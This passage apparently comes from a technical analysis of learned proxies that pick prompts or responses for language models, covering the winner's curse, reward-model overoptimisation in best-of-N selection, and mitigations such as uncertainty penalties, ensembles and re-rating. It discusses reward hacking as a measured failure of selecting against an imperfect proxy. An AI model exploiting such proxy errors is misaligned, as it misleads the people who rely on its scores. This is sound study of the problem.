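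Six prompts are too few to determine even a linear model. A linear model that predicts a prompt's average success from its embedding has 1,536 weights and a constant. Six prompts supply six equations, which leave at least 1,531 of these 1,537 numbers free. We could choose the numbers to fit all six prompts perfectly and give a seventh prompt almost any score.

Decision trees have the same problem in a different form. A tree splits the prompts by testing whether one of the 1,536 numbers is above some threshold. Six prompts usually have six different values of that number, which leaves five gaps for a threshold, so there are $1{,}536 \times 5 = 7{,}680$ possible tests. But there are only 31 ways to divide six prompts into two groups, so on average about 250 tests produce the same division of the training prompts. Those tests fit the ratings equally well but may put a new prompt in different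 groups. Which one the program uses depends on how it breaks ties, and adding more questions would not settle the choice, however many were added.

Training the proxy this way is like testing six drugs on thousands of patients each. We would measure the effects of those six very precisely but learn little about a seventh, unless we knew how the drugs worked. The proxy's only substitute for such knowledge is the embedding, which places texts with similar meanings close together. This helps if such texts have similar effects on the target model. The earlier examples give some reason to doubt that they do, since the step-by-step sentence and the APE instruction mean nearly the same thing but led to different answers about the runner's speed.

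The ten held-out prompts are a fairly easy test. One has three scholars contributing steps in turn, much like the panels of experts in the training set, and another includes the instruction to break the problem into "manageable steps". Even so, the proxy's accuracy on MAWPS and SVAMP is 10 to 16 points lower on these prompts than on its training prompts for GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2. Raising the number of training prompts from one to five improved accuracy on the new prompts by two to four points for every model on these two datasets. On GSM8K, it didn't reliably help, and for LLaMA-2 it lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 64.7%.

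The proxy did worst for TigerBot on MAWPS, where the proxy's accuracy on new prompts was 46.7% with one training prompt and 49.6% with five. Always predicting "correct" would have scored at least 58.6%. TigerBot answered 53.6% of these questions correctly with the best training prompt and 66.9% with the best new one. The proxy had apparently learned that TigerBot usually fails, and applied this to new prompts with which TigerBot usually succeeds. By the formula above, the proxy predicted success for at most about 28% of the new pairs. Those predictions were right 79.5% of the time, so its ranking may have been better than its accuracy suggests.

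The full method also considers 100 prompts that GPT-4 wrote after reading the original six. Many are metaphors, such as "It's like flying a kite. Every tug and adjustment affects its flight". The accuracy figures cover only the ten main held-out prompts, so they don't show whether the proxy can judge the GPT-4 prompts. The kite prompt's embedding presumably reflects kites and flying, but the prompt's effect on the answer probably depends on whether the model takes it as a request to work in steps.

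### Features that track difficulty

The loss function strongly pushes the proxy toward learning query difficulty first. Suppose half of the queries are easy, with 90% right answers, and half are hard, with 30%. Suppose also that two prompts have overall accuracies of 62% and 58%. A predictor that always predicts the overall rate of 60% has a cross-entropy of 0.673. Learning to tell easy queries from hard ones lowers this loss by 0.205, while learning to tell the two prompts apart lowers it by 0.0008. Learning difficulty therefore reduces the loss about 250 times as much, although only the prompt can be chosen.

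A tree-building program picks the tests that reduce the loss most, so it will tend to test the query's features near the top of each tree and the prompt's features further down. There, each branch holds few rows, and a four-point difference is hard to distinguish from noise.

The results with one training prompt suggest that much of the measured accuracy is of this kind. For GPT-3.5 on MAWPS, proxies trained on a single prompt were 76.7% accurate on the ten new prompts, compared with 80.3% for proxies trained on five. A constant guess is at most 66% accurate, so training on one prompt, with no other prompts to compare it to, gave at least three quarters of the five-prompt proxies' advantage over guessing.

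Features that predict difficulty in the training data can also fail to do so in new data. For example, long word problems may be hard in one collection because they need many steps, while those in another may need only a single sum and be long because of irrelevant details. A proxy trained on the first collection would predict too many failures on the second. If it lowered every prompt's score equally, their ranking would stay the same. A tree-based proxy might not do this, because the test that separates two prompts may be on the branch for short questions but not on the branch for long ones.

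### A target model that has changed

In this case, the proxy can be wrong even on queries and prompts from the training data, because the ratings describe a different model. Checking how similar a new query is to the old ones would not reveal the problem.

The three models in the original study had widely different success rates on GSM8K, and each did best with a different one of the six prompts. If the paper numbers its prompts from zero, the best was "The answer is:" for LLaMA-2, the step-by-step sentence for GPT-3.5 and the instruction to split the question into sub-questions for TigerBot. An operator who replaced LLaMA-2 with GPT-3.5 but kept the old proxy would get success estimates that were far too low and prompt recommendations suited to LLaMA-2.

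Changes in the overall success rate do less harm than changes in how much each prompt helps. Suppose prompt A used to succeed 30% of the time and prompt B 20%. If a better model raises these to 80% and 70%, the old proxy still picks the right prompt. But if A did better because it asked the model to work through problems, and the new model does this without being asked, A might reach 80% while B reaches 85%. The old proxy would then choose the worse prompt, with no sign of the error.

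Sun and colleagues tested transfer between datasets but not between models, so their results don't show how quickly ratings go out of date. Companies that offer models over the internet sometimes update them, so ratings can go out of date even when the operator has changed nothing.

### Reward models that read the answer

Recent research has focused more on reward models that score a finished answer than on prompt evaluators. Such a model can check the answer for mistakes, which a prompt evaluator can't do, so its task seems easier. Its failures suggest that prompt evaluators may also struggle, but this evidence is indirect because some of the failures concern the form of the answer.

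Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, survey reward models for mathematics, code and other reasoning. They conclude that many still generalise unreliably, particularly those that output only a score. Performance can fall when questions change in subject or difficulty, or when the reasoning comes in a different format. Changes in subject or difficulty correspond to unfamiliar queries and could affect a prompt evaluator in the same way. A change of format matters to it only indirectly, if a new prompt or target model produces answers that are harder to check.

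Liu and colleagues also report that when a language model judges answers by writing a critique, its skill as a judge is closely related to its skill at the task, especially in mathematics and coding. When a question is unfamiliar, such a judge can partly compensate by working it out. Boosted trees on embeddings can't do arithmetic, so they depend entirely on how closely a new question resembles past ones.

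*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) comes closer to testing unseen wordings. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers in different styles, such as a terse legal definition of armed robbery and a chatty explanation for teenagers. Each task also has four versions of the request, each making one of the answers the most suitable, and two paraphrases of each version. The benchmark measures whether a reward model picks the suitable answer and whether its ranking stays the same when only the wording of the request changes.

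Among 24 reward models, the highest accuracy on pairs of answers was 69.97%, where guessing gives 50%. The highest accuracy at picking the right answer out of four was 49.27%, where guessing gives 25%. The most accurate model on pairs ranked the four answers identically across all three wordings in only 58% of cases. The most accurate model at picking one out of four, a large language model asked to write out a full ranking, did so in 16% of cases.

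The consistency test is strict, because swapping the two worst answers counts as a change even if the top choice stays the same. The requests and answers are synthetic, and the answers differ in style rather than correctness, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether a model can recognise a right answer. Still, paraphrasing a request often changed the ranking, and a paraphrase is about the mildest change possible. A proxy built on embeddings could have the same weakness, since a paraphrase moves the embedding a little and can push one of its numbers across a tree's threshold.

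*MemReward* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports much better transfer. It trains a language model by reinforcement learning when only 20% of the training questions have known answers. The method links each question to its most similar labelled questions and to the model's reasoning and answers. A graph neural network passes information along these links to predict whether each unlabelled answer is right, and the language model trains on both true and predicted rewards.

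In the transfer test, the network learned from ten benchmarks and then supplied rewards for three new ones, covering competition mathematics, social situations and everyday physics. A 3-billion-parameter model had an average final score of 66.96%, compared with 67.19% when all rewards were true and 64.44% when it trained only on the labelled questions. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gap from training with all true rewards was 0.75 points.

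However, the language model's final score is a weak test of whether the predicted rewards were accurate. Luo and colleagues also flipped predicted rewards at random while training the smaller model. Flipping half of them left the predictions with no information about the true rewards, yet lowered the average score by only 1.01 points. On the ten original benchmarks, the method had gained 5.4 points over training on the labelled questions alone. If the flipping test started from the same score, about four fifths of that gain remained.

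Direct measurements of the predictions are more informative. The network was 86.1% accurate on validation questions from the ten benchmarks. Its precision and recall (the share of right answers it identified) imply that about 24% of the answers were right, so always predicting "wrong" would score about 76%. On separate test questions, the network reached 83.8%, while an ordinary neural network given only the query's embedding reached 73.5%. The query-only network is the closer of the two to a prompt evaluator, and it probably did no better than always predicting "wrong".

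The network's accuracy also stayed between 74.9% and 77.3% as the 3-billion-parameter language model changed over 410 steps of training. This is an encouraging sign that ratings may remain useful after the model changes, but the network received each new answer as input. A proxy that receives only the query and the prompt gives the same score however much the target model has changed.

The flipping test covers only random errors, which tend to cancel out over many answers. Luo and colleagues did not test systematic errors, such as a reward that is always too high for one style of answer, or check whether the language model learns to exploit them.

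## What happens when a mistaken proxy is maximised, and what limits the damage?

A prompt is more likely to get the highest score if the proxy overrates it, so picking the top-scoring prompt doesn't cancel the proxy's random errors the way averaging its predictions over many queries tends to.

Suppose that every candidate prompt would succeed 70% of the time on a certain query, and that the proxy's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10. The expected score of the winner among $N$ prompts is then

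$$0.70 + 0.10\,M_N$$

where $M_N$ is the expected value of the largest of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for 100. The winner's expected score is therefore 0.85 among ten prompts and 0.95 among 100, while its true success rate is still 0.70. This is the *winner's curse*, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, apply the term to choosing among a language model's responses.

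The curse does no harm in this example, because all the prompts are equally good. If they differ, selection helps, but by less than the scores suggest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected true reward of an option with a given score when the true rewards and the errors are both normal and the errors average zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true} \mid \text{score}] = \text{mean} + (\text{score} - \text{mean}) \cdot \frac{\text{Var(true)}}{\text{Var(true)} + \text{Var(error)}}$$

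If the prompts' true success rates vary around 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the errors are as before, the fraction is 0.2, so the winner's true improvement is a fifth of what its score indicates. Among ten prompts, the winner's expected score is 0.87 and its expected true success rate is 0.73. Among 100, these rise to 0.98 and 0.76. A longer list of prompts therefore helps a little, even with a proxy this noisy.

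### When the errors are uneven

Selection can do real harm if the proxy's errors are larger on worse prompts. This could easily happen when some candidates are unlike anything in the training data.

Suppose we choose the highest-scoring of ten prompts. Five are familiar, succeed 70% of the time and are scored with an error of 0.05. The other five are novel, succeed 60% of the time and are scored with an error of 0.20. For five draws, $M_5$ is 1.16, so the expected top scores are 0.76 for the familiar prompts and 0.83 for the novel ones. A novel prompt gets the highest score about 70% of the time, so the chosen prompt succeeds 63% of the time on average, compared with 65% for one chosen at random.

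If we subtract one standard deviation of error from every score, the expected top score is 0.71 for familiar prompts and 0.63 for novel ones, so a familiar prompt usually ranks first. A novel prompt still ranks first about 28% of the time, and the average success rate is 67%. If we subtract two standard deviations, a novel prompt ranks first about 6% of the time, and the average success rate rises to just over 69%.

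In *best-of-N*, which scores $N$ candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one, a proxy's errors matter only if they change the ranking. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all outputs correctly is optimal for this method.

### Why a low average error is not enough

A low average error limits the damage when the list of rated prompts is short. The loss on a query is at most the proxy's absolute error on the best prompt plus its absolute error on the chosen one. With six prompts, that can't exceed the sum of all six absolute errors. If the average absolute error on new queries is 0.02, following the proxy loses at most 6 × 0.02 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points, on average.

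The guarantee gets weaker as the list of prompts grows. Imagine 1,000 prompts, of which 999 succeed 70% of the time and one never works. The proxy is exactly right about the 999 but predicts that the last one always succeeds. Its average error is 0.001, yet maximising it selects the useless prompt every time, which lowers the success rate from 70% to zero. If a prompt has no ratings, the training error gives no information about the proxy's error on it.

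Fluri, Lang and colleagues studied this problem for learned rewards in general in a 2024 paper subtitled "Low training error does not guarantee low regret". Khalaf and colleagues class the paper among the accounts that attribute the problem to distribution shift, where optimisation leads to options that are rare in the training data.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how much can go wrong when the candidates are responses sampled from a language model. Let rewards run from 0 to 1, and let $\varepsilon$ be the proxy's root-mean-square error on the model's ordinary responses. The *coverage* $C$ measures how rarely the model produces the responses that an ideal chooser would want, and a higher value means that they are rarer. Once $N$ is large enough, the loss compared with the ideal chooser is at most of the order of

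$$\frac{C \ln(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

As $N$ grows, the first term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to include a good response, but the second term grows because the sample is also more likely to include a response that the proxy badly overrates. For example, if the proxy is right about 99% of responses and 0.3 too high on the other 1%, its root-mean-square error is only 0.03. A sample of ten responses includes an overrated one 10% of the time, but a sample of 100 includes one 63% of the time.

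Even with the best choice of $N$, the bound shrinks only in proportion to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can't do better in the worst case. They also prove that no method can always keep the loss below $\frac{1}{4}\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$ for coverage values of 16 or more. These results describe the worst possible arrangement of errors, so a real proxy may do much better. They also assume random sampling, which fits a program that writes new prompts better than a fixed list.

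### How success rises and then falls

Suppose a proxy ranks a model's responses correctly, except that the 5% with the highest scores are all wrong. Outside that group, let a response's chance of being right equal its position in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 0.95 just below the top 5%. The average success of best-of-N is then $\frac{N}{N+1} \times 0.95^{N+1}$:

| Candidates | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 50 |
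|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.07 |

With a few candidates, the proxy mostly helps avoid bad responses, but with 50, the sample almost always includes a response from the top 5%, and the proxy picks it.

Gao and colleagues measured this effect, known as *overoptimisation*, in 2022. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller proxies learned to predict its labels. The gold score of the chosen response followed a simple curve:

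$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d^2 = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Here $d$ measures how far selection shifts the distribution of responses, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. The distance grows slowly, from 1.2 with ten candidates to 1.9 with 100 and 2.4 with 1,000. If the peak came at 100 candidates, the whole gain would be lost at about five million candidates. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with up to 1,000 candidates and then tested it with up to 60,000.

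Larger proxies and more training data raised the peak, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The gold model's labels were perfectly consistent, so the experiment left out the errors that human raters make.

More recent tests that use answer correctness as the true reward show much steeper declines. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, sampled up to 512 responses per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. When the OASST reward model was used to select responses on GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 responses. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

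As $N$ grows, the average true reward of best-of-N changes direction at most once, provided the true reward itself changes direction at most once along the proxy's ranking. A few measurements are then enough to locate the peak. Khalaf and colleagues claim to prove this for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. For example, if the right answers are in the bottom 30% of the proxy's ranking and between the 90th and 99th percentiles, average success falls from 39% with one candidate to 26% with two, rises to 70% with 20 and drops to 37% with 100. When the true reward changes direction more than once along the ranking, it's safer to measure success at several values of $N$.

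Liu and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy at telling good answers from bad ones may not match its performance in best-of-N selection, so its accuracy may not show where the decline begins.

These experiments all concern responses. A list of candidate prompts is usually much shorter, which limits the damage selection can do, but the prompts may differ more from the training data than one model's responses differ from each other. In the original Prompt-OIRL study, adding more than a hundred unrated prompts slightly raised average success, so a longer list doesn't always do harm. Nobody appears to have measured how success changes as the list of prompts grows.

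### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

*Pessimistic scoring* subtracts a penalty from each score that grows with its uncertainty, as in the example with five novel prompts. The size of the errors is hard to know. To estimate it for unseen prompts, one could train six proxies, each leaving out a different one of the six training prompts, and measure each proxy's error on the prompt it left out. This takes little extra work because it uses existing ratings, but an estimate from six errors could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

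Yu and colleagues use unfamiliarity as a substitute for the size of the error. Their method, *caution*, works as follows:

1. Take the first ten layers of the reward model, which turn a question and response into a list of numbers, and freeze them.
2. Have the language model answer training questions. This step doesn't need the correct answers.
3. Train a second, smaller network to reproduce the frozen layers' output on these answers.
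4. For each new response, measure the squared difference between the two outputs. The difference should be small for familiar responses and large for unusual ones.
5. Put this difference and the reward model's score on a common scale, subtract a multiple of the difference from the score, and choose the response with the highest result.

The table shows accuracy in per cent. "Best" is the highest accuracy at any number of candidates, and "final" is the accuracy with 512. The second network trained only on answers from GSM8K, so the other two datasets test the method on unfamiliar questions.

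| Selection by | GSM8K, best | GSM8K, final | MATH-500, best | MATH-500, final | BIG-Bench Hard, best | BIG-Bench Hard, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Unfamiliarity only | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, combining the two scores worked best and prevented most of the decline. On the harder datasets, accuracy was higher when the system ignored the reward model and chose the most typical response. With the combined score, accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard still fell from 18.5% to 11.0%, so the penalty was too weak to counter a very bad reward model.

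A larger penalty might have helped, but the best size depends on how unreliable the reward model is, which is usually unknown. On GSM8K, giving the penalty 60% to 80% of the total weight worked well, while giving it 20% led to a final accuracy of 72.5%. For the main results, the paper's appendix gives the weight as 20% in its text and 80% in a table. Those results closely match the test with 80%, so that is probably the weight used.

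Part of the gain probably comes from penalising badly formatted answers. In one example, the response that the reward model ranked first among 1,000 was long, wrong and lacked the required final line. The penalty moved it to 996th place. Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems most responses contain the right answer, but some don't follow the required format, and the penalty filters these out. A prompt proxy can't benefit in this way because it doesn't take the response as input.

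Caution adds two network passes per response, which can run in parallel with the reward model. For a prompt proxy, one could instead train a small network on the embeddings of rated query-prompt pairs. But with only six training prompts, nearly every new prompt would look unfamiliar, so the penalty might rule out new prompts even when they are better. Suppose the five familiar prompts compete with a novel prompt that succeeds 80% of the time and is estimated with an error of 0.20. Without a penalty, the novel prompt is chosen 58% of the time. Subtracting one standard deviation reduces this to 30%, and average success drops from 76% to 73%.

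Caution also can't detect mistakes about familiar cases, such as outdated scores for a target model that has since changed.

Huang and colleagues apply pessimism differently, by limiting how strongly selection can favour any one candidate. Their method gives each candidate a weight

$$w_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\hat{r}_i - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\hat{r}_i$ is the candidate's score, $\beta$ controls how cautious the method is, and $\lambda$ is the number that makes the weights average 1. It then chooses at random with probabilities proportional to the weights. For three prompts with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, $\beta = 0.2$ gives weights of 2, 1 and 0, so the first wins two thirds of the time. With $\beta = 0.05$ it always wins, and with $\beta = 1$ it wins 40% of the time.

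For sampled responses, this method has the best possible worst-case guarantee, up to a constant factor, if $\beta$ is set correctly. The guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of candidates grows. But the right $\beta$ depends on $\varepsilon$ and $C$, which are usually unknown. On GSM8K, the method avoided the decline seen with best-of-N. Yu and colleagues object that it is too conservative in practice because it treats all unusual responses alike, including better ones. Both teams tested their methods only on responses.

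### Ensembles

An *ensemble* is a group of proxies trained separately. We can average their scores or subtract a penalty when they disagree. This works only to the extent that their errors differ. If each proxy has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the correlation between any two proxies' errors is $\rho$, then the average of $K$ proxies has an error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}}$$

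The table applies this to five proxies with $\sigma = 0.10$. The last column shows how far the winner's score exceeds its true success when all ten candidates are equally good.

| Correlation | Error of the average | Winner's expected overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.077 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.15 |

When all the proxies share the same error, averaging doesn't help. A penalty for disagreement doesn't help either, because they never disagree.

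Five copies of Prompt-OIRL's proxy, trained on the same rows with its published settings, would probably be identical because none of those settings adds randomness. Training each copy on different questions would reduce errors that come from a few unusual rows. Leaving out a different prompt from each copy, or hiding some of the embedding's numbers, might also make the copies disagree about new prompts, which would be a useful warning. But all the copies would learn the same error if raters favour tidy but wrong answers or the answer key contains a mistake, because they all learn from the same ratings.

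The evidence again comes from models that score responses. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports the benefit named in its title. Yu and colleagues cite later work by Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, and consider ensembles impractical because each reward model takes about as much compute to train as a base language model. This objection hardly applies to prompt proxies, because a laptop could train five in about four hours with no new ratings.

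### Unfamiliar queries and the best single prompt

A penalty for unfamiliarity doesn't help when the query itself is unfamiliar, because a penalty that depends only on the query lowers every prompt's score by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. For such queries, the system has to switch to another rule, and the obvious choice is to use the best single prompt.

The system can detect unfamiliar queries by measuring the distance from a new query's embedding to that of the nearest training query. If the distance exceeds the 95th percentile for ordinary held-out queries, the system uses the best single prompt. This takes little extra computation because the proxy already needs the embedding. But the system would needlessly switch to the single prompt on 5% of ordinary queries, and it could miss unfamiliar ones, such as a multi-step problem that shares its topic and wording with one-step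 problems.

Unfamiliarity alone may be a poor reason to ignore a proxy. In Sun and colleagues' transfer tests, which did involve choosing prompts, the proxy trained on SVAMP still beat the best single prompt from its training data by nearly five points on MAWPS questions, and the proxy trained on GSM8K did so by less than two. A detector that flagged every MAWPS question as unfamiliar would have lost these gains by switching away from the proxy.

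A more selective rule uses the best single prompt unless the proxy scores another higher by a set margin. In the earlier example with one easy and one hard query, the proxy scored prompt A 0.03 and 0.04 higher than prompt B, although B was the better default. With a required margin of 0.05, the system would have used B both times and succeeded 65% of the time instead of 57.5%, though it would still have missed the small gain from using A on the easy query. The rule also limits the possible damage, because if the system departs from the best single prompt on 10% of queries, its overall success rate can fall at most ten percentage points below that prompt's.

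This rule fails if the proxy is confidently wrong or the best single prompt is out of date. Choosing the margin also requires queries with known answers. Nobody appears to have tested such a rule for prompts.

The closest evidence comes from Khalaf and colleagues, who studied responses rather than prompts. They choose each candidate with a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \hat{r}}$, so a larger $\lambda$ puts more trust in the proxy, while $\lambda = 0$ ignores it and chooses at random. They set $\lambda$ by measuring true rewards once on a sample. In a simulation where the proxy was wrong about only the top 5% of responses, this method gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-N once there were roughly 50 candidates. If the proxy was always wrong, the best setting was $\lambda = 0$. For prompts, the best single prompt is a much better fallback than a random choice.

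### Running the target model again

The most direct safeguard is to run the target model with the chosen prompts on a sample of queries with known answers. If a prompt predicted to succeed 95% of the time succeeds only about 70% of the time, fifty answers are enough to show the gap. At the rate in Sun and colleagues' appendix, fifty answers from GPT-3.5-turbo would cost about three cents. But to measure a five-point difference between two prompts to within five points either way, we would need about 670 answers with each.

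The winner's curse also affects the new measurements. If ten prompts all have a true success rate of 70% and we test each on 100 questions, the highest measured rate will average 77%. The final estimate should therefore come from questions that weren't used to choose the prompt.

We can also add the new ratings to the training data and fit the proxy again. Gao and colleagues analysed this for language models trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model. In their formula, refreshing the reward model over $k$ equal training stages raises the final score by $\beta d \ln k$, where $\beta$ is a constant for this kind of training and $d$ is the total distance the model moves. Going from one stage to two adds $0.69\beta d$, but going from nine to ten adds only $0.11\beta d$. New ratings reduce the damage from moving beyond the data already rated, but in this formula they don't remove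 the loss from ordinary noise. Gao and colleagues derived this result from their fitted curves and did not test it.

Of these safeguards, only re-rating is already used in a method for prompts. QPO rates newly written prompts on the target model before training on them, but TRPrompt's comparison of the two methods doesn't show how much this step contributes. For responses, refitting the classifier during training helped PARED a great deal, but removing one badly chosen feature helped almost as much.

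Re-rating is also the only one of these safeguards that can detect a change in the target model. The sample should include some randomly chosen prompts as well as those the proxy scores highest, because otherwise prompts that the proxy underrates would be missed. The prompts should be re-rated on queries like those users currently send, since a prompt may do well on an old benchmark and badly on new kinds of questions.

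New ratings don't help if the rating process is wrong. An error in the answer key produces the same wrong rating each time, and raters who prefer neatly numbered steps will probably prefer them again.
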